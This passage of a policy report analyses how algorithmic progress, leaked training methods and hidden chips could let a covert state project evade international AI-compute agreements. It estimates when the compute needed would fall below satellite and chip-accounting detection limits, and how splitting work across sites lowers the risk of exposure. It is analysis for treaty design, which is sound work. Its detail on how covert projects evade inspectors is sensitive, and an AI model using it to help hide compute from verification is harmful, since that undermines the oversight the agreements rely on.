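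*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports a second set of experiments that support the same conclusion. The team trained small language models at two sizes, with and without various inventions. (Josephson, whose similar argument appeared above, is on the team, so the two sources are not independent.) The inventions they class as compute-independent, such as a better way of representing word order, together made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline in the larger ones. The experiments therefore show directly that compute-dependent inventions are a disadvantage at small scale, but the team relies on other people's results to show that they are an advantage at large scale.

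The two teams disagree about mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a twofold gain at any scale, while Sanderson and colleagues call it compute-dependent. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, supports the second view. It cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the gain was still growing with compute. If so, scale-dependent changes account for even more of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues thought.

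### The effect on a covert project

A covert project would be small compared with the leading AI companies, but not compared with these experiments. Eight H100-equivalents running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed take about two seconds to perform 10¹⁶ operations and 24 days to perform 10²². Any project large enough to worry inspectors could therefore use transformers at a scale where they are hundreds or thousands of times as efficient as LSTMs. It would still benefit from past gains, but their dependence on scale gives two reasons to expect smaller gains in future.

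The published rates of algorithmic progress partly reflect growing compute rather than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they estimate that it is always exactly twice as efficient as those. A developer whose compute stopped growing would no longer get the 63% annual improvement.

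Forethought tries to separate the two effects, using figures that differ from those in the current version of the paper. It estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 (3.5 times a year) as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold (1.9 times a year) for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the slower rate comes from one invention, the transformer.

The savings are also smaller for smaller training runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two new methods would each cut the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run tenfold, but for a 10²⁵ FLOP run only fivefold. The first method would reduce a 10²⁶ FLOP run to 10²⁵ FLOP, so adding the second would cut it only another fivefold, for a total of 50-fold rather than 100-fold. If most future improvements also save less on smaller runs, a projection that repeats the same yearly saving for five years will overstate the total.

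Neither point refutes the higher estimates of catch-up progress. MIRI's 16-fold rate comes from comparing real models with the same scores, most of them trained with far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used. Those savings occurred at a scale a covert project could reach, though they might not continue as its runs got smaller.

It is also unclear whether scale dependence extends beyond pre-training. Forethought knows of no study that measures it for reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successful attempts. A model too weak to solve any of the problems has nothing to learn from, which suggests that this training works better at larger scale. Forethought thinks this is likely but says the evidence is inconclusive.

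### Ideas spread more easily than chips

A covert project might be able to copy whatever other developers discovered after the agreement began. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that consulted 20 experts, examines how AI companies could protect such discoveries and lists 44 routes by which an outsider could obtain them. A company can keep a trained model on a few well-guarded servers, but its knowledge of how to train one is spread among code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short, and workshop participants thought that the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

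The experts thought that even the least capable adversaries could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely. To resist the most capable adversaries, a company would need isolated facilities, staff vetted to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that these measures would change how AI companies work and that some might be impossible without government help. These are expert judgements about what could happen. The researchers do not estimate how many ideas have leaked or how long a typical one stays secret.

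Some methods are much harder to copy. A company's complete training system can contain tens of thousands of lines of code. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* also lists large collections of practice tasks, software designed for particular hardware, and algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. A covert project that obtained one of these algorithms might not have enough chips to benefit from it fully.

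A stolen training method is also useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. This limits the danger from small groups, but a state with thousands of hidden chips could have all three. It could then use the method in every model it trained, whereas stealing a model would give it only that model. Stolen methods would therefore be most useful to the violators that verification is mainly meant to catch.

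### Research on little hardware

A covert project could also make its own discoveries, with AI systems doing much of the work. If many copies of an AI system that can do research found better algorithms, the same chips could run more copies, or more capable ones, which could find further improvements. Progress could then speed up without new hardware. Scher and colleagues warn that such a loop could produce much more capable systems within months or a couple of years, and that more efficient algorithms could make up for limits on hardware.

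Some evidence suggests that such research wouldn't need much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues the 36 pre-training innovations behind the earlier finding that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed half of them. Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

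Sanderson and colleagues put the training compute of the basic transformer in the original 2017 paper at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which eight H100-equivalents could now perform in about 12 minutes. That figure excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, but it shows that researchers can discover a scale-dependent improvement long before they have enough compute to get its full benefit.

The reply is that researchers need large experiments to know which discoveries are worth keeping. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a researcher who tested only the smaller models would have discarded the compute-dependent methods. A researcher could also keep a method that stops working at larger scale. Forethought cites research which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but hurts when there is enough. A thousand AI researchers with no large cluster could produce many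 ideas but have no reliable way to choose among them.

Careful measurement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, which predate the A100, and could still see that the transformer's curve was steeper. But they could not establish how large its advantage would become, and their estimates ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

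Barnett's result also has two limits. It counts innovations without weighting them by how much each contributed, so the half that needed little compute may account for much less than half of the gain. And the compute needed to develop the innovations that took significant resources has doubled each year.

The cost of a final training run is a poor measure of what a developer needs, although DeepSeek is sometimes cited as proof that clever methods can replace hardware. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final run for its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total. Not all of the difference is research spending, because the servers also had other uses.

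The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to progress slowly for this reason. In one branch of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else.

That would be a severe disadvantage in a race, and it would stop the project from testing ideas at the largest scales, but the project could still do serious research. Even with 10,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a thousand test runs of 2 × 10²² FLOP each in 39 days. Each run would be larger than those for which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3,360-fold gain.

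No one knows how far automation would make up for this. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says researchers understand less about how much such automation would accelerate AI capabilities. The timing of an agreement also matters. Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement mainly to control training. They say that if systems able to automate AI research already existed, governments would also have to control how people ran them, which would be more invasive. A member of the AI Futures Project similarly considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI systems have automated programming.

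### Restricting research as well as training

If ideas spread but chips do not, an agreement has to specify how much new research to allow. MIRI's draft and *AI 2040: Plan A* take opposite approaches to this.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 30% of peak speed, they would need 3.3 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 12 days to reach 10²². The cluster limit therefore makes the ban fairly hard to evade, but it would not stop someone from carrying out a smaller run without the required approval.

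The draft's ban on research protects these limits. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to monitor would shrink just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues think that any verification system that wasn't draconian could work for only a few years at that rate, because consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

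They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, for which they quote a 7.2-fold saving in compute, or about two years of average progress. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold saving on the translation tasks in the original transformer paper, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352-fold at the larger scale of 2023. A jump of that size could make the limits obsolete with almost no warning. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute than today's methods, and Scher and colleagues say their agreement could not withstand such a change.

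Besides questioning researchers and protecting whistleblowers, inspectors would check that runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods. A new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The check could catch a developer who used the results openly, but not a covert project that used them only at its hidden site. The ban would affect that project mainly by leaving it less to copy. Once research elsewhere stopped, the project would have only existing knowledge and its own discoveries.

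### Letting compute grow while limiting algorithms

*AI 2040: Plan A* came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies, and spreading power among more companies and countries. It would not stop AI development. Forethought reports that the largest training runs would still grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while algorithmic progress slowed.

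The reasoning is that a covert project can copy new algorithms but not new chips, so it falls further behind if declared AI improves mainly because declared data centres get larger. Regulators would therefore steer companies towards the kinds of improvement that are hardest to copy. The participating countries would also see all AI research, and could agree to ban any line of it that one of them considered dangerous. Companies would have less reason to race for discoveries they could no longer keep to themselves.

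The plan recommends publishing all of this research so that outsiders can check companies' claims about safety. The AI Futures Project accepts that algorithms would then probably reach covert projects, and that nobody could take back a new approach to AI once it was public.

The table compares the two designs.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Grows to 10³² FLOP in 2035 |
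| AI research | Banned if it advances general AI or weakens verification | Open to all, with bans on lines that the parties consider dangerous |
| New algorithms a covert project could copy | Few, if the ban works | Everything published |
| Covert project compared with declared AI | Could overtake it | Falls further behind |

A covert project could fall behind declared AI and still be powerful. At 30% of peak speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year. That is a ten-thousandth of the training run planned for 2035, but a hundred times the size of today's largest. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the parties fear. If they fear that a rival will gain a military or economic lead, a large declared stock of AI offers some protection. One argument in the debate over the scenario was that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under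 Plan A, but might bring a lot in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and larger AI projects elsewhere would not protect against that danger.

Tom Davidson, who has written for Forethought on how AI might speed up its own development, objects that Plan A would accumulate "dry tinder" by letting an enormous stock of chips build up while barring their owners from using them for the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, the owners could quickly switch the chips to that research, and progress could be far more explosive than if the chips had never existed. A member of the AI Futures Project has suggested studying a version that relies mainly on limiting compute, which would avoid this problem and be easier to enforce.

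MIRI's draft has a milder form of this weakness because it lets existing chips keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. They estimate that if governments destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the economic benefits of today's AI, and rely instead on verification and the threat of intervention.

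Limits on research are hard to enforce under either design. Inspectors under MIRI's draft would have to stop experiments that need only a few chips. Under Plan A, the growth in compute would make discoveries harder to prevent. Forethought illustrates this with the transformer. If nobody had invented it yet, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM with today's compute, so researchers would almost certainly notice it. Larger runs might also reveal improvements that have no visible effect at today's scale.

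Some critics of Plan A also want governments to restrict the publication of AI research. That would make copying harder for most people, but perhaps not for the states most able to run a covert project. One reply was that if American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any breakthrough and either could exploit it in secret. Restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI had become.

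Forethought concludes that if most improvements are scale-dependent, a cap on training would stay effective for longer than MIRI assumes, so a research ban would be less necessary. But it concludes that Plan A would then be less likely to succeed in holding back algorithms while compute grows.

The first conclusion is weaker than it looks. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years. At Forethought's slower rate of 1.9 times a year, this takes just over four years. The slower rate would therefore give a cap without a research ban less than two extra years. The cap would gain much more time without another invention as important as the transformer, which accounts for nearly all of Forethought's rate, but nobody can guarantee that there won't be one.

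## When would required compute fall below the detection limits?

No published study appears to give a date when the compute needed for a covert project will fall below what inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten supply the best estimate of the physical limit, but they treat each facility size as a snapshot. They write that the speed of algorithmic and hardware progress will determine how long today's enforcement measures stay viable, but they leave estimating that speed to future work. The dates below are therefore this report's own illustration, not a published forecast. They combine the published 10 MW limit with published rates of progress and some assumptions.

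### The closest published horizons

*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, gives a rough time horizon. It considers a government that keeps hidden the 1.5% or so of chips that inspectors fail to trace. According to the essay, the AI Futures Project calculates that such a government would need "somewhere north of a decade" to turn those chips into a decisive strategic advantage. This is an estimate of how slowly a hidden project would advance while the agreement held back the algorithms it could copy. It is not an estimate of when the required compute would fall below the detection limit, because the hidden chips are below that limit from the first day.

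The essay also describes a situation much closer to required compute falling below the detection limits. It argues that once a dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of hardware a university owns, agreements between governments that distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It forecasts, without giving a calculation, that this problem will become pressing within a few decades. That is much longer than the few years Scher and colleagues expected if the compute needed fell threefold a year, partly because the essay's forecast assumes that governments would take steps to slow the fall.

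### What a 10 MW site can compute in a year

A site of 10,000 H100s, about the largest that could escape a satellite search without any disguise, can already do a lot of training. Berg and Ho assume that chips in a large training run achieve 40% of their peak speed. An H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, half its 8-bit speed, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the site could perform

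10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

It would reach about 1.9 × 10²⁶ at 30% of the 8-bit peak, as in the earlier tables. The calculations below use the lower figure.

Berg and Ho estimate that GPT-4's training run used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could repeat it about six times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, xAI's training of Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the site four years.

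A more direct test is to compare the site with the limits in proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre proposes 10²⁷, as do Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Banned above | Proposed by | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
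|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 3 days | 80 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 800 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 8 years | 80,000 |

Someone could violate either of the two lower caps within a month at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. For those caps, the required compute has already fallen below what physical searches can reliably detect, so inspectors would have to rely on other means.

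Governments would have to keep lowering the higher cap to cover the same capabilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so it is less safe than it looks. If the compute needed for those capabilities fell threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to come down to 1.25 × 10²⁶ after 1.9 years. From then on, a 10 MW site could exceed the cap by running for a year.

### One training run is not a research effort

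These comparisons count only the final training run, but the research leading up to it takes much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

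To calculate the split, Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's total compute expenses with its own estimates of the cost of training each model OpenAI published or released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For released models, it counted only the run that produced the released version. It left out "derisking runs", the trials a company does before committing to a big run.

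OpenAI's total research compute is uncertain. Another Epoch AI article, which relies on projections reported by The Information, lists OpenAI's 2024 costs as $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". If those two sums made up all of OpenAI's research compute, final runs would account for about an eighth of it. The breakdown also covers only one company in one year, although Epoch AI says experiments take more compute than final runs at other AI laboratories too.

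The size of the final training run is also a poor guide to how far a developer has advanced. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an exception to the company's usual increase of about 100-fold with each generation.

If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, developing a model like GPT-4 from scratch would need about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s 20 months. Developing one like Grok 4 would need 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take the same chips 40 years.

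A covert project could avoid some of this expense. Epoch AI points out that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Some companies come close to doing this. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that DeepSeek stayed close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But all three Chinese developers were following a frontier that others had paid to explore.

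### Starting values for required compute

Nobody has published an estimate of the compute a covert project would require at the start of an agreement, so the starting value has to be an assumption. The table gives figures for comparison. The first four rows divide the number of operations by what one H100 can do in a year. The fifth assumes OpenAI paid $2 an hour for each H100, and the last is Epoch AI's conversion of OpenAI's disclosed total electrical capacity.

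| Effort | H100-equivalents working for a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's final training run | 1,700 |
| Ten times that, to allow for research | 17,000 |
| Grok 4's final training run | 40,000 |
| Ten times that, to allow for research | 400,000 |
| OpenAI's research and development in 2024 | 285,000 |
| All of OpenAI's data centres in 2026, including those that serve customers | 1.7 million |

Anthropic's spending gives an estimate similar to the one from OpenAI's research budget. Epoch AI cites reporting by The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training its models. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 234,000 H100s for a year.

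Two starting values, 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, cover most of this range. The lower value suits a project that copies much of what others have learned, and the higher one suits a project that has to do research on the scale of a leading company. Both values are assumptions, and an agreement that began later would start with a larger number because leading companies keep expanding. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

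Some goals need much less compute. Repeating only GPT-4's final training run would take 1,700 H100-equivalents for a year, which is already far below the physical limit.

### The crossing formula

Let R be the required compute when the agreement begins and D the detection limit, both in H100-equivalents. Algorithmic progress divides the required compute by a every year, so after t years the project needs R / aᵗ. Better energy efficiency multiplies the number of H100-equivalents in a site of fixed power by h every year, so a 10 MW site then holds D × hᵗ. The project fits into the site when the two are equal:

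R / aᵗ = D × hᵗ, which gives t = ln(R / D) / ln(a × h).

Suppose a project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start, the limit is 10,000, and a is 3. If the project gets no new chips, h is 1. It then needs about 33,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 11,000 after two, and reaches the limit of 10,000 after 2.1 years. If it can keep replacing its chips and h is 1.4, the required compute meets the limit after 1.6 years. Both are then about 17,000 H100-equivalents, which a 10 MW site can hold by that time.

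The table gives the crossing time in years for a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Three of the rates of algorithmic progress come from studies already described. Ho and colleagues estimate roughly 3 (from 2024) and 6 (from 2025), and 16 is MIRI's median for catching up with existing models. The rate of 1.3 is an assumption about a project cut off from outside research. It happens to match the slowest rate Gundlach and colleagues derived for very small training runs, but nobody has measured the rate for such a project.

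| Yearly fall in compute (a) | R = 100,000, no new chips | R = 100,000, new chips (h = 1.4) | R = 1,000,000, no new chips | R = 1,000,000, new chips (h = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8.8 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

If an agreement began in January 2027 and kept new chips away from the project, required compute would fall below the detection limits sometime between late 2027 and mid-2044. At a rate of 3, this would happen in early 2029 for the smaller project and early 2031 for the larger one.

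New chips shorten the wait most when algorithms improve slowly. At an algorithmic rate of 1.3, they cut it by more than half, because hardware is then improving faster than algorithms. At a rate of 16, they shorten it by only a month or two. Chip tracking would therefore add the most time under an agreement that also slowed research. The faster hardware rate of 1.6 that Scher and Thiergart cite would change the answers only slightly, to 1.5 and 2.9 years when a is 3.

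The formula depends only on the ratio of R to D. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out that careful disguise could let a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents go unnoticed. If it did, a project needing 1,000,000 would fall below the detection limit as early as the table gives for one needing 100,000, and the smaller project would already be below it.

### More ambitious targets

A covert project to build something well beyond today's models would start with a larger R, but multiplying R by ten would delay the crossing by only ln 10 / ln a years, which is 2.1 years when a is 3.

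When Epoch AI introduced its catalogue of data centres, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends continued. Berg and Ho calculated that an American national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents if it spent the same share of the economy on chips as the country had spent on the Apollo programme. It could then complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, using around 500 times as much compute as any model at the time of their analysis.

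If the compute required falls threefold each year, then with no new chips, a project that initially needed 2.5 million H100-equivalents would fall below the detection limit after 5.0 years, and one that needed 27 million would do so after 7.2 years. The second project starts with nearly eleven times as much hardware to hide but takes only about two years longer to become small enough.

A rate of 3 may be too fast for such projects because they could not learn from a stronger model. At 1.9, Forethought's estimate for small runs of constant size, the crossings would come after 8.6 and 12.3 years. At 1.3, they would come after 21 and 30 years.

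### Experiments that do not shrink

The formula applies one rate to all of a project's compute. If the compute needed for experiments falls more slowly than the compute needed for final training runs, the total will fall below the detection limits later than the formula predicts. The delay can be large because experiments use most of the compute.

Suppose a project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and divides them as OpenAI divided its research spending in 2024, with 10,000 for final runs and 90,000 for everything else. If the compute needed for both fell threefold a year, the total would reach the detection limit of 10,000 after 2.1 years. If the compute for everything else fell only 1.3-fold a year, reaching the limit would take 8.4 years. If it didn't fall at all, the total would stay above 90,000 and the project would never fit below the limit.

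The compute needed for experiments would probably also fall somewhat, and a covert project could skip experiments whose results were already public. But without a measured rate of decline for experiments, the short crossing times in the table are most reliable for a project that mainly reproduces existing work and least reliable for one that has to explore.

### A project that starts before the crossing date

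The crossing date also depends on how long the project can take. The starting values above assume one year. A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents for one year could instead use 10,000 for ten years, even if algorithms never improved.

A patient government would therefore have no reason to wait for the crossing date. It could fill a site to the detection limit on the first day and work continuously while its methods improved. In the early months it would complete only a small part of the total, but each month's computing would count for more than the last. If the work can be divided up freely, the project finishes after

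T = ln(1 + (R / D) × ln a) / ln a years.

The table compares this with a project that waits until the crossing date and then works for a year. Both are limited to 10,000 H100-equivalents and get no new chips.

| Yearly fall in compute (a) | R = 100,000, starts at once | R = 100,000, waits | R = 1,000,000, starts at once | R = 1,000,000, waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.9 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
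| 3 times | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 16 times | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

When algorithms improve slowly, starting immediately makes a big difference. At a rate of 1.3, the smaller project would finish almost four years before its crossing date. An agreement that successfully slowed research would therefore gain less time than the crossing date suggests.

In practice the work can't be divided so freely. A developer can't easily switch a half-finished training run to a better method, and some of the early work would be obsolete by the end. Chips would also break over such a long period. Berg and Ho add that scaling up takes time however much hardware is available, because developers have to do experiments and trial runs in sequence. They think this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. These delays would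 affect a large declared project as well as a hidden one, but they make the shortest times in the table doubtful.

### The limit from chip accounting

The same method works for chip accounting. Let A be the number of H100-equivalents that could be missing from the accounts without anyone noticing when the agreement begins. If inspectors always miss the same share of a growing stock, the gap grows by a factor of g each year, and the required compute falls below it after

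t = ln(R / A) / ln(a × g) years.

According to Epoch AI, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued and the accounts got no more accurate, g would be 2.6. If factories stopped making chips, or inspectors tracked every new one, the gap would stay the same and g would be 1.

The table gives the crossing time in years for four values of A, using a rate of 3 for algorithmic progress. The values come from the estimates described earlier: the two ends of the Plan A range (applied to the world's stock at the end of 2025), Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute smuggled into China, and Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure for unaccounted-for chips.

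| Missing at the start (A) | R = 100,000, constant gap | R = 100,000, growing gap | R = 1,000,000, constant gap | R = 1,000,000, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 280,000 | already below | already below | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 660,000 | already below | already below | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | already below | already below | 0 | 0 |

By most of these estimates, a project that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents could take them from the existing gap. A project that needed 1 million would have to wait at most about a year, unless the accounts were as accurate as the lowest estimate implies.

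### Why the physical limit comes first

For a covert project on a single site, the lower of the two limits determines when the required compute falls below both, and the physical limit is lower for every figure in the table. Smugglers are thought to have brought enough compute into China to fill 66 undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, or 29 at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval. Even 0.1% of the world's stock of compute would fill two such sites.

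Detecting smaller buildings would therefore delay the crossing date for a single site, but modest improvements in the accounts would not. Suppose inspectors halved the gap in the accounts from a million H100-equivalents to 500,000. A project that needed 100,000 would still be below the accounting limit and above the physical limit of 10,000, so its crossing date would still be 2.1 years away. The accounts would become the tighter limit only if they missed fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents worldwide.

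The order can change for a project spread across several sites, because the physical limit applies to each site separately. Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at spreading AI training across many smaller clusters, which are harder for inspections to find, though they note that records of each chip's movements would still work. Ten sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each could hold the smaller project today, and 100 such sites could hold the larger one. Each site would be at the edge of what satellites can find, so the chip accounts would become the main limit on the total. If a million chips really are missing, neither project would have to wait for better algorithms.

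But every extra site is another chance to be found. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of exposing any one site (an invented figure) and exposures are independent. A project with ten sites would have a 60% chance of keeping them all hidden, but one with 100 sites would have less than a 1% chance. Splitting the work would therefore help the smaller project much more than the larger one. It would also slow training runs that need constant communication between sites, though it would affect separate experiments less.

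A project spread over several sites would face a gradually lower risk of discovery as its compute needs fell. The larger project needs 100 sites at the start. If its compute needs fell threefold a year, it could use 34 sites after one year, 12 after two and four after three. On the same 5% assumption, the chance that inspectors would expose at least one of the sites in use would fall from over 99% to 83%, then 46%, then 19%.

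## How much can a projected date be trusted?

The projected crossing dates could easily be wrong by several years, mainly because nobody knows how fast a covert project's algorithms would improve. The dates also assume that an agreement is meant to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach. If the parties instead want to stay ahead of a rival while their own AI improves, the compute the rival needs may never fall below the detection limit.

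### Errors in the starting figures

The crossing formula uses the starting compute R and the detection limit D only as a ratio. A tenfold error in either one therefore moves the crossing date by

ln 10 / ln(a × h) ≈ 2.3 / ln(a × h) years,

where a is the yearly fall in the compute needed and h is the yearly gain in energy efficiency. If a is 3 and the project gets no new chips, so that h is 1, the date moves by 2.1 years. The table gives the shift for other rates. The first two columns of results also show how long a project would take to close a tenfold gap between R and D.

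| Yearly fall in compute (a) | Tenfold error, no new chips | Tenfold error, new chips (h = 1.4) | Twofold error, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | gap never closes | 6.8 years | gap never closes |
| 1.3 times | 8.8 years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |

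The compute a project needs and the detection limit could each realistically be off by a factor of ten. The earlier tables assume starting requirements of 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think disguise might raise the detection limit from 10,000 H100-equivalents to as many as 100,000. At a rate of 3, a requirement of 1,000,000 would fall to a limit of 10,000 after 4.2 years. If both figures were actually 100,000, the requirement would be at the limit from the first day.

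### Errors in the rate of algorithmic progress

The uncertainty about *a* is greater. Epoch AI's review of the published estimates gives the 2025 result of Ho and colleagues a range of 2 to 50 times a year. With no new chips, a project would take 3.3 years to close a tenfold gap at the bottom of that range and about seven months at the top.

Other estimates hardly narrow this down. Epoch AI reports that recalculating the 2024 estimate of about threefold a year with updated data widened its interval to between 1.5 and 64. At those rates, closing a tenfold gap could take from under seven months to 5.7 years. Parker Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated a threefold yearly rate in a separate analysis, with an interval from 2 to 40.

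Errors in the estimated yearly rate of progress matter far more at the low end of the range than at the high end. MIRI's two headline results, 16-fold and about 60-fold, differ almost fourfold, but the higher rate shortens the time needed to close a tenfold gap by only three months. Lowering the rate from 3-fold to 1.3-fold lengthens that time by 6.7 years. It would therefore be most useful to know how fast a project progresses when cut off from outside research, which nobody has measured.

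The rate of algorithmic progress matters most, partly because it determines how far errors in the other inputs move the date. A tenfold error in R or D moves the date by one year if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, but by almost nine years if it falls 1.3-fold. The rate of hardware improvement matters less. For a project that can keep replacing its chips, using the fastest published value of h (1.6) instead of the slowest (1.26) shortens the time needed to close a tenfold gap by about three months when a is 3, and by a year and a half when a is 1.3.

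### Fixed and moving targets

Better algorithms and cheaper chips help everyone who can get them, including the developers a covert project is trying to match. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the result with a simple model. A developer spends an amount i on compute, which buys f_h(i) operations, and its algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance

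p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year (Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect) and the same spending buys better performance (the performance effect).

They illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large investor is the first to train a model with a new capability. The company can do so later, and the individual later still, but by then the large investor's models are much better. In practice the leaders' advantage has grown even faster, because AI companies increased their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and most of the increase came from the largest investors.

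The crossing formula describes only the access effect. For a party that fears falling behind, what matters is the compute needed to match the best declared AI, and that requirement grows with the compute of the declared developers. Suppose that the leading declared project has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and doubles them every year, while a covert project has 10,000 and gets no new chips. Both use the same algorithms, which improve threefold a year. To match the declared project after t years, the covert one would need

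R(t) = 1,000,000 × 2ᵗ.

The rate of algorithmic progress does not appear in this formula because both sides benefit equally from it. The compute the covert project needs doubles every year, so a project that starts with a hundredth of that amount has only 1/3,200 of it after five years with the same chips. Replacing the chips would not close the gap, because the capacity of a 10 MW site would grow only 1.4-fold a year. On these assumptions, there is no crossing date.

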